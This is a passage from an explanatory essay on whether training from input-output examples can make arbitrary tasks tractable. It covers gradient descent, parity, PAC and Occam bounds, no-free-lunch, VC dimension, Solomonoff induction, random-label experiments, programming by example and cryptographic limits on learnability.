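# Whether learning from input-output examples makes arbitrary tasks tractable

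## Telling a machine what to do by giving examples

Machine learning produces a program without anyone writing its steps. A person supplies example inputs with the outputs they want, or scores the program's outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it does well. In ordinary programming, the person has to know the steps first. For example, the developer of an online shop can say what should happen when a customer puts an item in the basket, write that rule, and test it before the shop opens.

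People easily do many things for which nobody can write the rules. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gave the example of recognizing faces. We can pick out a face we know among a million, but we usually cannot tell how we do it. Similarly, a cyclist can stay upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but memorizing this rule doesn't help anyone ride. This observation is now called Polanyi's paradox, after his dictum that "we can know more than we can tell". According to an article in Communications of the ACM, people have often seen it as the main obstacle to early artificial intelligence, especially in perception.

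Examples can stand in for an explanation, because a person who cannot explain a judgement can still make it. Someone who cannot say how she recognises her brother can still go through ten thousand photographs and mark the ones he is in. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of detecting the phrase that wakes a phone's voice assistant. A microphone delivers about 44,000 numbers a second, and no programmer knows a rule for telling from those numbers whether someone said the phrase, but anyone who can hear the recordings can label them. People often teach each other this way too. Polanyi pointed to students who learn to identify diseases and rocks from specimens, and who have to discover for themselves something their teacher could not put into words.

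### Terms

An input-output pair is one input and the output wanted for it, such as a photograph and the word "brother". Training receives a set of these pairs as its specification. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) write the set as a finite sequence, S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)), and illustrate it with papayas, where each x records a fruit's colour and softness and each y records whether it was tasty. Training produces a rule that gives an output for every possible x, including those for fruit that nobody has tasted.

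A task is a function from inputs to wanted outputs, together with the distribution of the inputs, which is how often each kind turns up. The definition includes the distribution because a program may recognise faces well in passport photographs and badly in footage from a dark car park. The hypothesis class is the set of functions a learning method can choose from. Training error is the error on the pairs used in training, and error on new inputs is the error on fresh draws from the same distribution. The two can differ, since a program that has stored every training photograph has no training error but may be useless on the next photograph. Practitioners therefore hold back some pairs as a test set.

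A task is tractable if the data and computing time it needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. For inputs of length n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. A tractable task can still be impractical. A method that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as tractable, but it needs 10²⁰ steps at length 100. An exponential method may be fast enough if the inputs are never longer than twenty bits.

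"Arbitrary" is the most slippery word in the claim that examples make arbitrary tasks tractable. It can mean any of these:

- *Every function.* There are 16 inputs of four bits, and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to attach a one-bit answer to each. With twenty bits there are over a million inputs, and almost all of the possible functions have no description much shorter than the full table of answers.
- *Every computable function*, meaning every function that some program calculates if it has unlimited time. For some of these even the best program takes far too long to run.
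- *Every efficiently computable function*, one that some program calculates in polynomial time. Here a usable program exists, and the difficulty is to find it from examples.
- *Every task people care about.* This is no mathematical class at all. It includes recognising faces, and also writing a good summary, for which no single correct output exists.

The claim fails on the first reading, because the answers already seen don't constrain the others. On the last reading, it is an empirical claim worth taking seriously. Much disagreement about what machine learning can do comes from people interpreting the claim differently.

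### One step of training, and then many

Supervised learning trains a model on input-output pairs. In most current work, the model is a neural network, which is made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Each setting of the weights defines a function, and the set of all these functions is the hypothesis class.

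The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly changing its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the smallest case, the model has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. Suppose the task is to triple a number, the training set is the single pair (2, 6), and w starts at 1.

1. The model outputs 1 × 2 = 2. The wanted output is 6, so the loss, as squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16.
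2. A nudge of w to 1.01 would give an output of 2.02 and a loss of about 15.84. The loss falls by about 0.16 for a change of 0.01, which is a slope of roughly −16. Calculus gives the slope exactly, as 2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16.
3. The slope is negative, so w should go up. The size of the move is the slope times a small number, the learning rate, here 0.05. The new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.
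4. The model now outputs 3.6, and the loss is (3.6 − 6)² = 5.76.

A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps w is about 2.988. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would instead overshoot to 5.8 and raise the loss to 31.36.

This model learned to triple its input without being told to, because among functions of the form w times x, only w = 3 fits the pair. In a wider hypothesis class, "add 4" would have fitted the pair equally well. But a narrow class can exclude the correct function. No value of w turns an input of 0 into an output of 32, so this model could never learn to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, however many pairs it received.

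In a full network the step is the same but changes all the weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in a single pass backwards from the loss through the layers. Using the whole set of pairs would take too long, so training usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch, then moves on to the next. Sometimes the quantity people care about has no useful slope. For instance, the share of photographs a network gets wrong usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, so practitioners train on a smooth substitute.

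According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?*, the hope is that a trained model will give accurate outputs on most of its training examples and on new examples that are not too different from them. A model that recognises cats may fail if the photograph is upside down.

### Text and rewards as sources of training

Labelling is slow, and the largest current models mostly avoid it by training on pairs taken from text. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If each word counts as one token, the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" supplies five pairs: "The" with the wanted output "cat", "The cat" with the wanted output "sat", and so on. The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 2.3 if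 that probability was 0.1 and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. Training then uses gradient descent as before, though with billions of weights or more. These pairs specify how people's writing continues, which overlaps only partly with what is true.

Reinforcement learning trains a program on rewards instead of correct outputs. A reward is a number that rates an output or a series of actions. For example, a Go program can train on whether it won each game, without a record of the best move in each position.

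### Parity

A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones among chosen input bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. For example, the inputs might have four bits, with the first, third and fourth chosen.

| Input | Chosen bits (1st, 3rd, 4th) | Ones among them | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last two inputs differ only in the second bit, which is not one of the chosen bits, so their outputs are the same. Changing any one of the chosen bits flips the output. The learner is given only the inputs and outputs, and has to work out which bits were chosen.

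Parity is the example from here on because it reverses the situation with faces. A programmer who knows the chosen bits can write a one-line program that adds them up and takes the remainder after division by 2. Labels are easy to generate and contain no mistakes, and no one can dispute the right answer. If examples were enough for any task with a short and fast program, parity should be easy to learn.

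### The strong claim and its sources

The strong claim is that we can automate any task we can give examples of. It comes partly from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which gave learning its first widely used mathematical definition. Valiant counted a program as learned if it was produced by any means other than explicit programming. He had in mind skills such as recognising a table, for which people find it hard to say what algorithm they use.

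His definition concerns yes-or-no questions about a list of true-or-false facts. The learner can request positive examples, which are drawn from an arbitrary probability distribution, and in some versions can also ask whether a particular case is positive. A class of programs is learnable if a single procedure works for every program in the class and every such distribution, runs in polynomial time, and very probably returns a program that is very nearly right. With the accuracy parameter set to 100, the procedure must succeed at least 99 per cent of the time, where success means returning a program that never accepts a negative case and misses at most 1 per cent of positive cases, weighted by how often they occur.

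Valiant proved that three restricted families of logical expressions are learnable, but he did not claim that arbitrary tasks are. He thought it likely, based on evidence from cryptography, that some easily computed functions are not learnable. If he had been right about how narrow the learnable classes are, a teacher would have to break a complicated concept into simpler ones, name them and put them in order, much as a programmer does.

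The optimism came later, with the success of large networks. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to win an image-recognition contest with one in 2012, recalled in O'Reilly's interview *Ilya Sutskever* realising that with a very large, deep network and a lot of data "you will almost necessarily succeed". He expected this in perception because people recognise an object in a fraction of a second even though neurons are slow, so the brain can only be using a few steps, each with many neurons working in parallel. A network of 10 or 15 layers has room for that many steps. If the network can represent a good solution, he said, all that remains is to get the data and train it. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto shorten this to a rule that a big ten-layer network can do anything a human can do in 0.1 seconds.

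The argument is good for vision and speech, but it has two gaps. It shows that suitable weights probably exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. It also covers only tasks that people do almost instantly. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person minutes and a long series of dependent steps, so the slowness of neurons gives no reason to think that ten layers would be enough.

Andrej Karpathy, then an AI researcher at Tesla, gave the claim its best-known form in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He compared training to compiling, with the data set and network design as the source code and the finished weights as the program that runs. For "a large portion of real-world problems", he wrote, collecting the data is much easier than writing the program. As evidence, he listed fields where trained networks had replaced hand-written code or were replacing it, including image recognition,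 speech, translation and Go. He expected the change to reach any setting where the program is not obvious but its performance can be evaluated repeatedly, and he later put even more weight on automatic checking. By 2025 he had added a "Software 3.0", in which people program a language model by writing to it in English, as Trencseni (2025) reports in *Karpathy*.

"A large portion" is less than "any", and a list of successes cannot close the gap, because it leaves out the tasks that people tried and gave up. To get from Karpathy's observation to the strong claim takes an argument with four premises:

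1. The examples specify the task: they rule out the functions that people do not want.
2. A network can compute the wanted function, and feasible training finds weights that do so.
3. Someone can supply what the training needs, whether correct answers, intermediate steps or a check on the outputs.
4. The trained network behaves correctly on the new inputs it meets in use.

Which premise is most in doubt depends on the task. For faces, people can supply the answers and networks can clearly learn to give them, so the open question is how a network will behave on faces and cameras unlike those in its training set. For parity, correct answers are easy to generate, and the uncertainty is whether training will find the chosen bits. For an unproved theorem, nobody has a proof to supply as the answer, but a program can check a proposed proof line by line. The effect of a school reform on pupils'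 earnings at fifty is harder to learn, because the correct output arrives decades later and is mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened to them.

The fourth premise is also the one on which the evidence people can gather differs most between written and trained programs. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, observed that both run in much the same way, as a sequence of instructions that a machine carries out. People can study a written program's code, ask whoever wrote it, or prove, laboriously, that it matches its specification. They can prove that a deep network's arithmetic is right, but this is little evidence that the program recognises faces. Karpathy conceded the point in his essay, where he expected that in many applications people would have to choose between a 90 per cent accurate model they understand and a 99 per cent accurate one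 they do not.

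## What a finite set of examples can specify

The strong claim's first premise is that the examples specify the task, which anyone can check by counting when the inputs are very small. Three bits give 8 possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign a one-bit answer to each input. Suppose the target function is the parity of the first and third bits, and a teacher supplies the answers for the six inputs from 000 to 101. Each input-answer pair halves the number of functions that still fit, so six pairs leave 4 of the 256.

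| Function | Inputs 000 to 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fits all six pairs | 0 | 0 |
| B | fits all six pairs | 0 | 1 |
| C (the wanted parity) | fits all six pairs | 1 | 0 |
| D | fits all six pairs | 1 | 1 |

On each unseen input, two of the four functions output 0 and two output 1. A seventh pair would leave two functions, which would differ on the last input. However many pairs are given, the functions that fit them split evenly between 0 and 1 on any input the pairs leave out.

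A learner that considers only parity functions needs far fewer examples. There are 8 of these functions on three bits, one for each choice of bits (choosing none gives the function that always outputs 0). The outputs for 100, 010 and 001 show whether each bit is among those chosen, so three input-output pairs identify the function. The difference comes from an inductive bias, which is a restriction on the functions a learner considers or a preference among those that fit the examples equally well.

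### No free lunch

Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises his theorem as showing that every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs averages 50 per cent over all yes-or-no problems. Practitioners often choose between two methods by training both on some of the pairs and keeping the one that does better on the rest. Averaged over all possible functions, keeping the worse one would work just as well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives a version for single tasks: for every learner, there is a task on which it very probably does badly but which some other learner gets entirely right.

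The usual reply is that the tasks people care about are not a random sample of all functions. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has a short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in 524,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter. So an average over all functions is almost entirely an average over random-looking functions with no pattern to learn.

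To find out whether real data are like this, they trained networks on labelled data sets and used the networks' predictions to compress the labels. Labels take few bits to record if the network gives them high probability, but the compressed network also counts towards the total. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small images, the total was well below what random labels would need. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and online clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. These networks also did well, even though neighbouring cells in such an "image" have no spatial relation.

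This is good evidence against the uniform average but weaker evidence about tasks in general, because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise the related possibility that classifying and standardising data helps put simple patterns into it.

### How many examples a short program needs

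If the learner restricts itself to a finite class of functions, a short calculation gives the number of pairs that is enough:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of pairs, |H| is the number of functions in the hypothesis class H, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the largest acceptable share of new inputs on which the learned function is wrong, and δ is the acceptable probability of drawing a misleading set of pairs. The formula assumes that the target function is in H, that the labels are correct, and that the pairs and the new inputs come independently from the same distribution. The learner may return any function in H that fits all the pairs.

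1. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than ε of inputs. The chance that a bad function fits one random pair is less than 1 − ε.
2. The chance that it fits all m pairs is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the pairs is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
4. Setting this equal to δ and taking logarithms gives the formula for m.

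Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published a result of this kind in 1987 in *Occam's Razor*, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. For example, let H be all programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. H contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, and ln(2¹⁰⁰⁰) is about 693. For 99 per cent confidence, δ is 0.01, and ln(100) is about 4.6. With 1 per cent error, m = (693 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 69,800 pairs.

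The class has more members than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of its size. Learning a program ten times as long takes about ten times as many examples. Any function with a short program can therefore be learned from a moderate number of examples, if we ignore the computing time needed to find a program that fits. The next section covers that computing time.

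By contrast, the formula is not useful for the class of all functions. For 20-bit inputs, ln|H| is about 727,000, so the formula gives a requirement of about 73 million pairs, although only about a million different inputs exist.

Parity functions need few examples by this measure. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them on 100 bits, and the formula gives about 7,400 pairs. Fewer are enough if all inputs are equally likely, because two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of the inputs, so each random pair rules out any given rival with probability one half. After 110 correct pairs, the chance that any rival remains is below one in a thousand. Any difficulty in learning parity on 100 bits must therefore come from something other than the number of examples needed to specify the function.

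The programs in the class don't have to be equally likely. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) gives a version of the bound in which every program f starts with a prior probability p(f), and ln(1/p(f)) replaces ln|H|. The number of pairs needed falls as the prior probability of the wanted program rises. If that probability is one in a million, about 1,840 pairs are enough for the same error and confidence.

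### VC dimension and identification in the limit

In the mathematical model, a network's weights can take any value, so the number of functions is infinite and ln|H| is no use. Theorists instead use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions in a class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

For example, Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a buyer who predicts whether a mango is good by drawing a straight line across a chart of colour and softness. Whichever way someone labels three mangoes at the corners of a triangle, some line separates the good from the bad. With four at the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, and every other arrangement of four also has a labelling that no line can separate. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore 3. For parity functions on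 n bits, it is n.

If a class of functions has a finite VC dimension, then with enough input-output pairs the training error of every function in it is probably close to its error on new inputs, whatever the distribution. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no number of pairs gives this guarantee for every distribution. The dimension can be very different from the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

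The two errors can be close to each other and still both be large. If good mangoes lie inside a ring on the chart, no straight line will separate them well from the bad ones. The buyer will be able to tell, because the training error will be high too.

In 1967, Gold studied a different kind of success, which he called identification in the limit. A learner receives an endless stream of sentences from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it names the right language and never changes its answer. This guarantee is stronger in one way, since the final answer is exactly right, not just nearly right. However, it sets no limit on how long the learner takes, and the learner may never be able to tell that it has finished.

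Gold showed that correct sentences alone are often not enough to identify a language. Suppose one possible language contains every string of a's, and for each length there is another that contains only the strings up to that length. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language that stops there, then adds "aa" and repeats it until the learner guesses the next language, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails to learn that finite language. If it makes all of them, each string of a's eventually appears, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on the infinite language.

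Counterexamples remove the problem, because the learner can guess the infinite language until someone marks a string as incorrect. Ordinary text contains few strings marked this way, although no teacher arranges it to mislead the learner either.

### Solomonoff induction

A learner with a prior still has to get it from somewhere. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed one that would work for any computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the task as predicting the next bit of a sequence. The ideal learner combines all computable predictors, giving each a starting weight that roughly halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. After each new bit, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave the bit. The combined prediction is the weighted average of the individual predictions.

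The ideal learner therefore gives short programs the most weight at first, and soon gives little weight to programs that predict badly. Sterkenburg shows that if the sequence comes from a program with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the ideal learner's total loss exceeds that program's loss by at most 1,000, however long the sequence. Loss here is measured as for a language model, but with base-2 logarithms. If the program is always certain and right, its own loss is zero. The ideal learner loses at least 1 each time it gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

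No computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence in the long run, by an argument that goes back to Putnam in 1963. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence by running it at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

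Any practical version of Solomonoff prediction must leave out some computable patterns. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run. The ideal makes a preference for short programs exact, but someone still has to choose the programming language, and a pattern with a short program in one language can need a long one in another.

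### Networks that fit random labels

For some years, many researchers hoped that the limited capacity of networks would explain why they do well on new inputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as before. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, without the usual methods for discouraging memorisation.

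| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

With random labels, the networks learned the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Training took only a little longer than with the correct labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger version of Inception reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Networks could also fit images made of pure noise.

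This should not have been possible if the hypothesis class were small enough for the VC guarantee to be useful. When so many functions fit the examples, the guarantee provides almost no information about the one that training returns. Yet the same networks, when trained on true labels, recognised most new images correctly, so the capacity of the class could not account for both results.

*Deep learning* (2021), a review from a statistical viewpoint, argued that when several functions fit the examples perfectly, training seems to favour some over others. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on randomly labelled images first can help a network learn a later task, so the network had learned something about the images themselves. This initial training can also hurt if the later layers become too specialised.

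In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that older theory already covered the case. For example, a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power can fit pure noise, but it stays close to a line when the data lie on one, because a line fits them with the lowest penalty. Wilson also reproduced the central result with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that isn't a neural network. It fitted noisy image labels perfectly and still did reasonably well on new images. To get a guarantee, he uses a weighted bound like the one above, but replaces the size of the class with the size of the compressed network. This can give a useful guarantee for a network with billions of weights if its file compresses well.

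Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds are valid but think they leave the main question open. The bounds are tight only if functions that fit the data are also compressible, which depends on the data. Calling a preference for simple functions "Occam's razor" does not show that those functions are likely to be right. The two sides agree that a flexible class can learn well if its preferences suit the task, and that the input-output pairs alone do not determine the function. The remaining dispute is about why the preferences of trained networks suit so many real tasks, and Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that nobody has a general explanation.

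### Requirements that pairs state badly

Most of these guarantees concern the average error on inputs from one distribution. People often want things that an average doesn't measure.

A prohibition applies to every input. Suppose a customer-service program must never reveal a card number. Each input-output example can show a harmless reply to one message, but a finite set of examples doesn't specify the replies to messages outside it. Testing can't rule out violations either. If 10,000 random messages produce no violation, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million messages a day, that still allows up to about 300 violations a day. The rate could be higher under attack, because attackers choose their messages deliberately.

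Rare cases may be missing from the pairs. If a situation comes up once in 100,000 inputs, a random set of 69,800 pairs has about an even chance of containing no instance of it. A program that gets every such case wrong can still easily meet the target of 1 per cent error. For a medical program, that situation could be a dangerous drug interaction. People can add examples of a rare case on purpose, but only if they have thought of it.

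Some requirements concern many outputs together. A bank may want its lending program to approve equally qualified applicants from two regions at the same rate, and no single application and decision can satisfy or break that rule. Privacy can also depend on several outputs, because two averages can together reveal a salary that neither reveals alone. If ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and after one leaves the other nine earn 49,000 on average, the person who left earned 500,000 − 441,000 = 59,000.

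Other wishes depend on context that the input leaves out. One person wants a report summarised in two lines before a meeting, and another wants two pages to study. If the input is only the report, no function fits both examples, because they give different outputs for the same input. Adding the reader and the purpose to the input solves this in principle, but the examples then have to cover many more combinations.

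Labels also include the mistakes of whoever made them. Random mistakes mostly increase the number of pairs needed. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the correct function disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels, while a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs disagrees with 18 per cent, so with enough pairs the correct function still fits best. But if a radiologist always misses small fractures, a function that also misses them fits the labels better than the correct one. More labels from the same radiologist only make the worse function more certain to be chosen, because the pairs specify the radiologist's judgement, including its errors.

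### Formal specifications and plain-language instructions

A formal specification states a requirement for all inputs, in a language precise enough for a program to check. For sorting, the output must be in ascending order and must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. These two conditions cover every possible list, which no finite collection of sorted lists can do. But nobody can write conditions like these for whether a photograph shows a particular person.

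*Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey by Chaudhuri, covers research on finding programs that both fit the data and meet formal conditions. Some of these programs place a neural network inside a written rule, which uses the network's output only when a test shows that the situation allows it. To check safety, a verifier tries to prove that the whole program stays safe whatever the network outputs. A prohibition can therefore hold on every input even though the network learned from examples. Chaudhuri notes that direct verification of neural networks has worked only for fairly small ones. The method needs a condition that someone can write down, such as a limit on a robot's speed.

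Plain-language instructions are easier to write and can cover cases that no input-output pair shows. "Keep only the surname, but treat 'van' and 'de' as part of it" states an exception that might not appear in a hundred ordinary names. But the instruction is ambiguous about surnames that come first, as in Hungarian. A language model can often infer what the writer probably meant because it has learned from text. The instruction can be short partly because the model has already learned from a great many examples.

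Input-output pairs can help a user check how a program has interpreted an instruction. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) compared the language model GPT-4o with genetic programming, which starts from random programs and repeatedly alters and selects them. The experiments varied the number of pairs, and one GPT-4o prompt combined pairs with a description. Neither method clearly outperformed the other.

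### Programming by example

Programming by example is the hardest test of this premise, because the user supplies one or two pairs and expects the program to work on the whole column. Suppose a spreadsheet user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". At least five simple programs fit:

| Program | Output for "Alan Mathison Turing" |
|---|---|
| Always write "Lovelace" | Lovelace |
| Copy the last eight characters | n Turing |
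| Copy the second word | Mathison |
| Copy everything after the first space | Mathison Turing |
| Copy the last word | Turing |

Microsoft Excel's FlashFill, which Sumit Gulwani described in 2011, uses a strong inductive bias to choose a program from the examples it is given. Its programs belong to a small language for spreadsheet text, with operations such as copying part of a cell, adding fixed text and joining the pieces. FlashFill keeps a compact record of all the programs in this language that fit the examples, and ranks them by simplicity. Programs with fewer separate cases and fewer pieces rank higher. So do programs that copy from the input instead of writing fixed text, and those that find a place by a pattern, such as the start of a word, instead of by counting characters.

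In the example, this ranking puts "always write Lovelace" and "copy the last eight characters" low. The other three programs are all simple, so a preference for simplicity alone does little to separate them. The user has to look down the column and correct a wrong row, which gives FlashFill another pair. How much that pair helps depends heavily on the row. "Alan Turing" with the answer "Turing" fits all three programs, while "Alan Mathison Turing" with the same answer rules out all but the one that copies the last word.

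A small language makes the ranking manageable, but it excludes most programs. Language models can propose programs in a general language such as Python, which brings back the full ambiguity. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) observes that most work on inferring programs from input-output pairs assumes the pairs determine a single program. Chan and Cotterell drop this assumption and let the learner choose which inputs to ask about.

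Their method first has a language model write many programs that might fit. It runs them all on a sample of inputs and groups together those that give the same outputs. It then asks for the correct answer on the input expected to narrow down the groups most, removes the programs that got it wrong, and repeats. It stops when one group holds more than half of the remaining probability. If every answer gives at least one bit of information, and the right group starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the method stops after at most ten questions. It returns the right group if no wrong group had a higher starting probability. Random inputs usually give the learner less information, because most of the remaining programs agree on them.

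Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a set of 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines. They hid the functions' names, which would have revealed what many of them do, and allowed at most 30 pairs for each. The best of their six models, Qwen2.5-32B, started with ten pairs and found a correct program for 29.9 per cent of functions when it chose its own questions, and for 41.5 per cent with the new method. The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for the smaller Olmo3-7B, but Ministral-8B did worse with the new method. All six are small open models, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

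The models often could not write any program that fitted the pairs, and these failures had nothing to do with ambiguity. Other failures came from the prior. In all six models, the group with the highest starting probability was the right one much less often than that probability implied, so many runs stopped early with a wrong program that had fitted every pair so far. Chan and Cotterell add that the functions in the benchmark may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the models' guesses might be better calibrated for the programs users want.

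## Whether training can find the function in feasible time

The second premise of the strong claim is both that some network of usable size computes the wanted function and that training finds the weights for it. A network could fail at parity because it has too few units to compute it, or because gradient descent never reaches the right weights. Adding units fixes the first problem but may not help with the second.

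### What networks can compute

In 1989, Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units in that layer. This is the universal approximation theorem, the best-known result here. It doesn't limit how many units are needed or give a way to find the weights from examples, though people often cite it as a reason to expect that networks can learn anything.

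A network can compute any function from a string of bits to 0 or 1 by using one unit for each input whose output should be 1. That unit outputs 1 on its own input and 0 on every other. To pick out 1011, for example, a unit can add the first, third and fourth bits, subtract the second, subtract 2, and replace any negative result with 0. This gives 1 for 1011 and 0 for any other input. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs. This network is just a stored table, and for a typical function of 100 bits it needs more than 10²⁹ units.

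Cleverer designs can't avoid this for most functions, as Shannon showed in 1949 with a counting argument. In a circuit with 20 input bits and 30,000 AND, OR and NOT gates, recording each gate's type and the sources of its inputs takes fewer than 32 bits per gate. So there are at most 2⁹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, but there are 2¹'⁰⁴⁸'⁵⁷⁶ functions from 20 bits to one bit, and almost none of them has a circuit this small. In general, most functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates.

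The same counting argument applies to networks. A network of fixed design with a trillion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 trillion possible settings. There are 2 to the power of 17.6 trillion yes-or-no functions of a 44-bit input, which is less than six characters of text, so the network can't compute most of them.

No program can compute certain functions, by an argument that goes back to Turing's work in 1936. Suppose the input is the text of a program, and the desired output is 1 if that program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. If a program H computed this function, a programmer could write a second program that runs H on its own text, then loops forever if H outputs 1 and stops if H outputs 0, so H would be wrong about the second program. For any one input length, the answers form a finite table, so a suitable network exists, but no procedure can produce the right network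 for every length. Examples are also hard to get, because running a program can show that it stops but cannot show that it will run forever, however long someone waits.

Much smaller networks are enough for functions that ordinary programs compute quickly. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite a proof that if a program computes a yes-or-no function in T steps, a network of size on the order of T² can compute it too. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, show how to translate the program into a network. For inputs of a given length, the program becomes a circuit with on the order of T log T gates, and one unit can replace each gate. If a unit outputs 1 when its sum is at least zero, then x + y − 3/2 gives AND, x + y − 1/2 gives OR, and 1/2 − x gives NOT. A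 program that runs for a million steps becomes a circuit with about 20 million gates, multiplied by a constant that depends on the program.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that only k + 1 units in one hidden layer can compute the parity of k chosen bits exactly. The output depends only on c, the number of ones among those bits. A network can compute c − 2[c − 1] + 2[c − 2] − 2[c − 3] and so on, where the brackets turn negative numbers into zero. As c goes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, this sum goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. About 50 units are therefore enough for 50 bits, so any difficulty in learning parity must come from training.

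### A limit from cryptography

If training always found the best-fitting weights in feasible time, networks could learn every efficiently computable function. A network of polynomial size can compute any such function, and a polynomial number of input-output pairs is enough to make the best fit accurate on new inputs. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that learning all these functions in feasible time is impossible if even mild cryptographic assumptions hold. The argument applies to every efficient learning method, whether or not it uses gradients.

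1. It starts from a one-way function, which is quick to compute but which no efficient method can invert, except with negligible probability, when the input is random. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.
2. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. This is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string.
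3. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had shown in 1986 how to turn such a generator into a family of pseudorandom functions. Suppose the generator doubles the length of a string. The function starts from a secret key of, say, 128 bits. For each bit of the input it applies the generator and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. After the last bit, it outputs the first bit of the string that remains. An input of 100 bits takes 100 applications of the generator.
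4. They proved that no efficient method can distinguish such a function, with a random key, from one whose outputs are all coin flips. This holds even if the method chooses which inputs to see.
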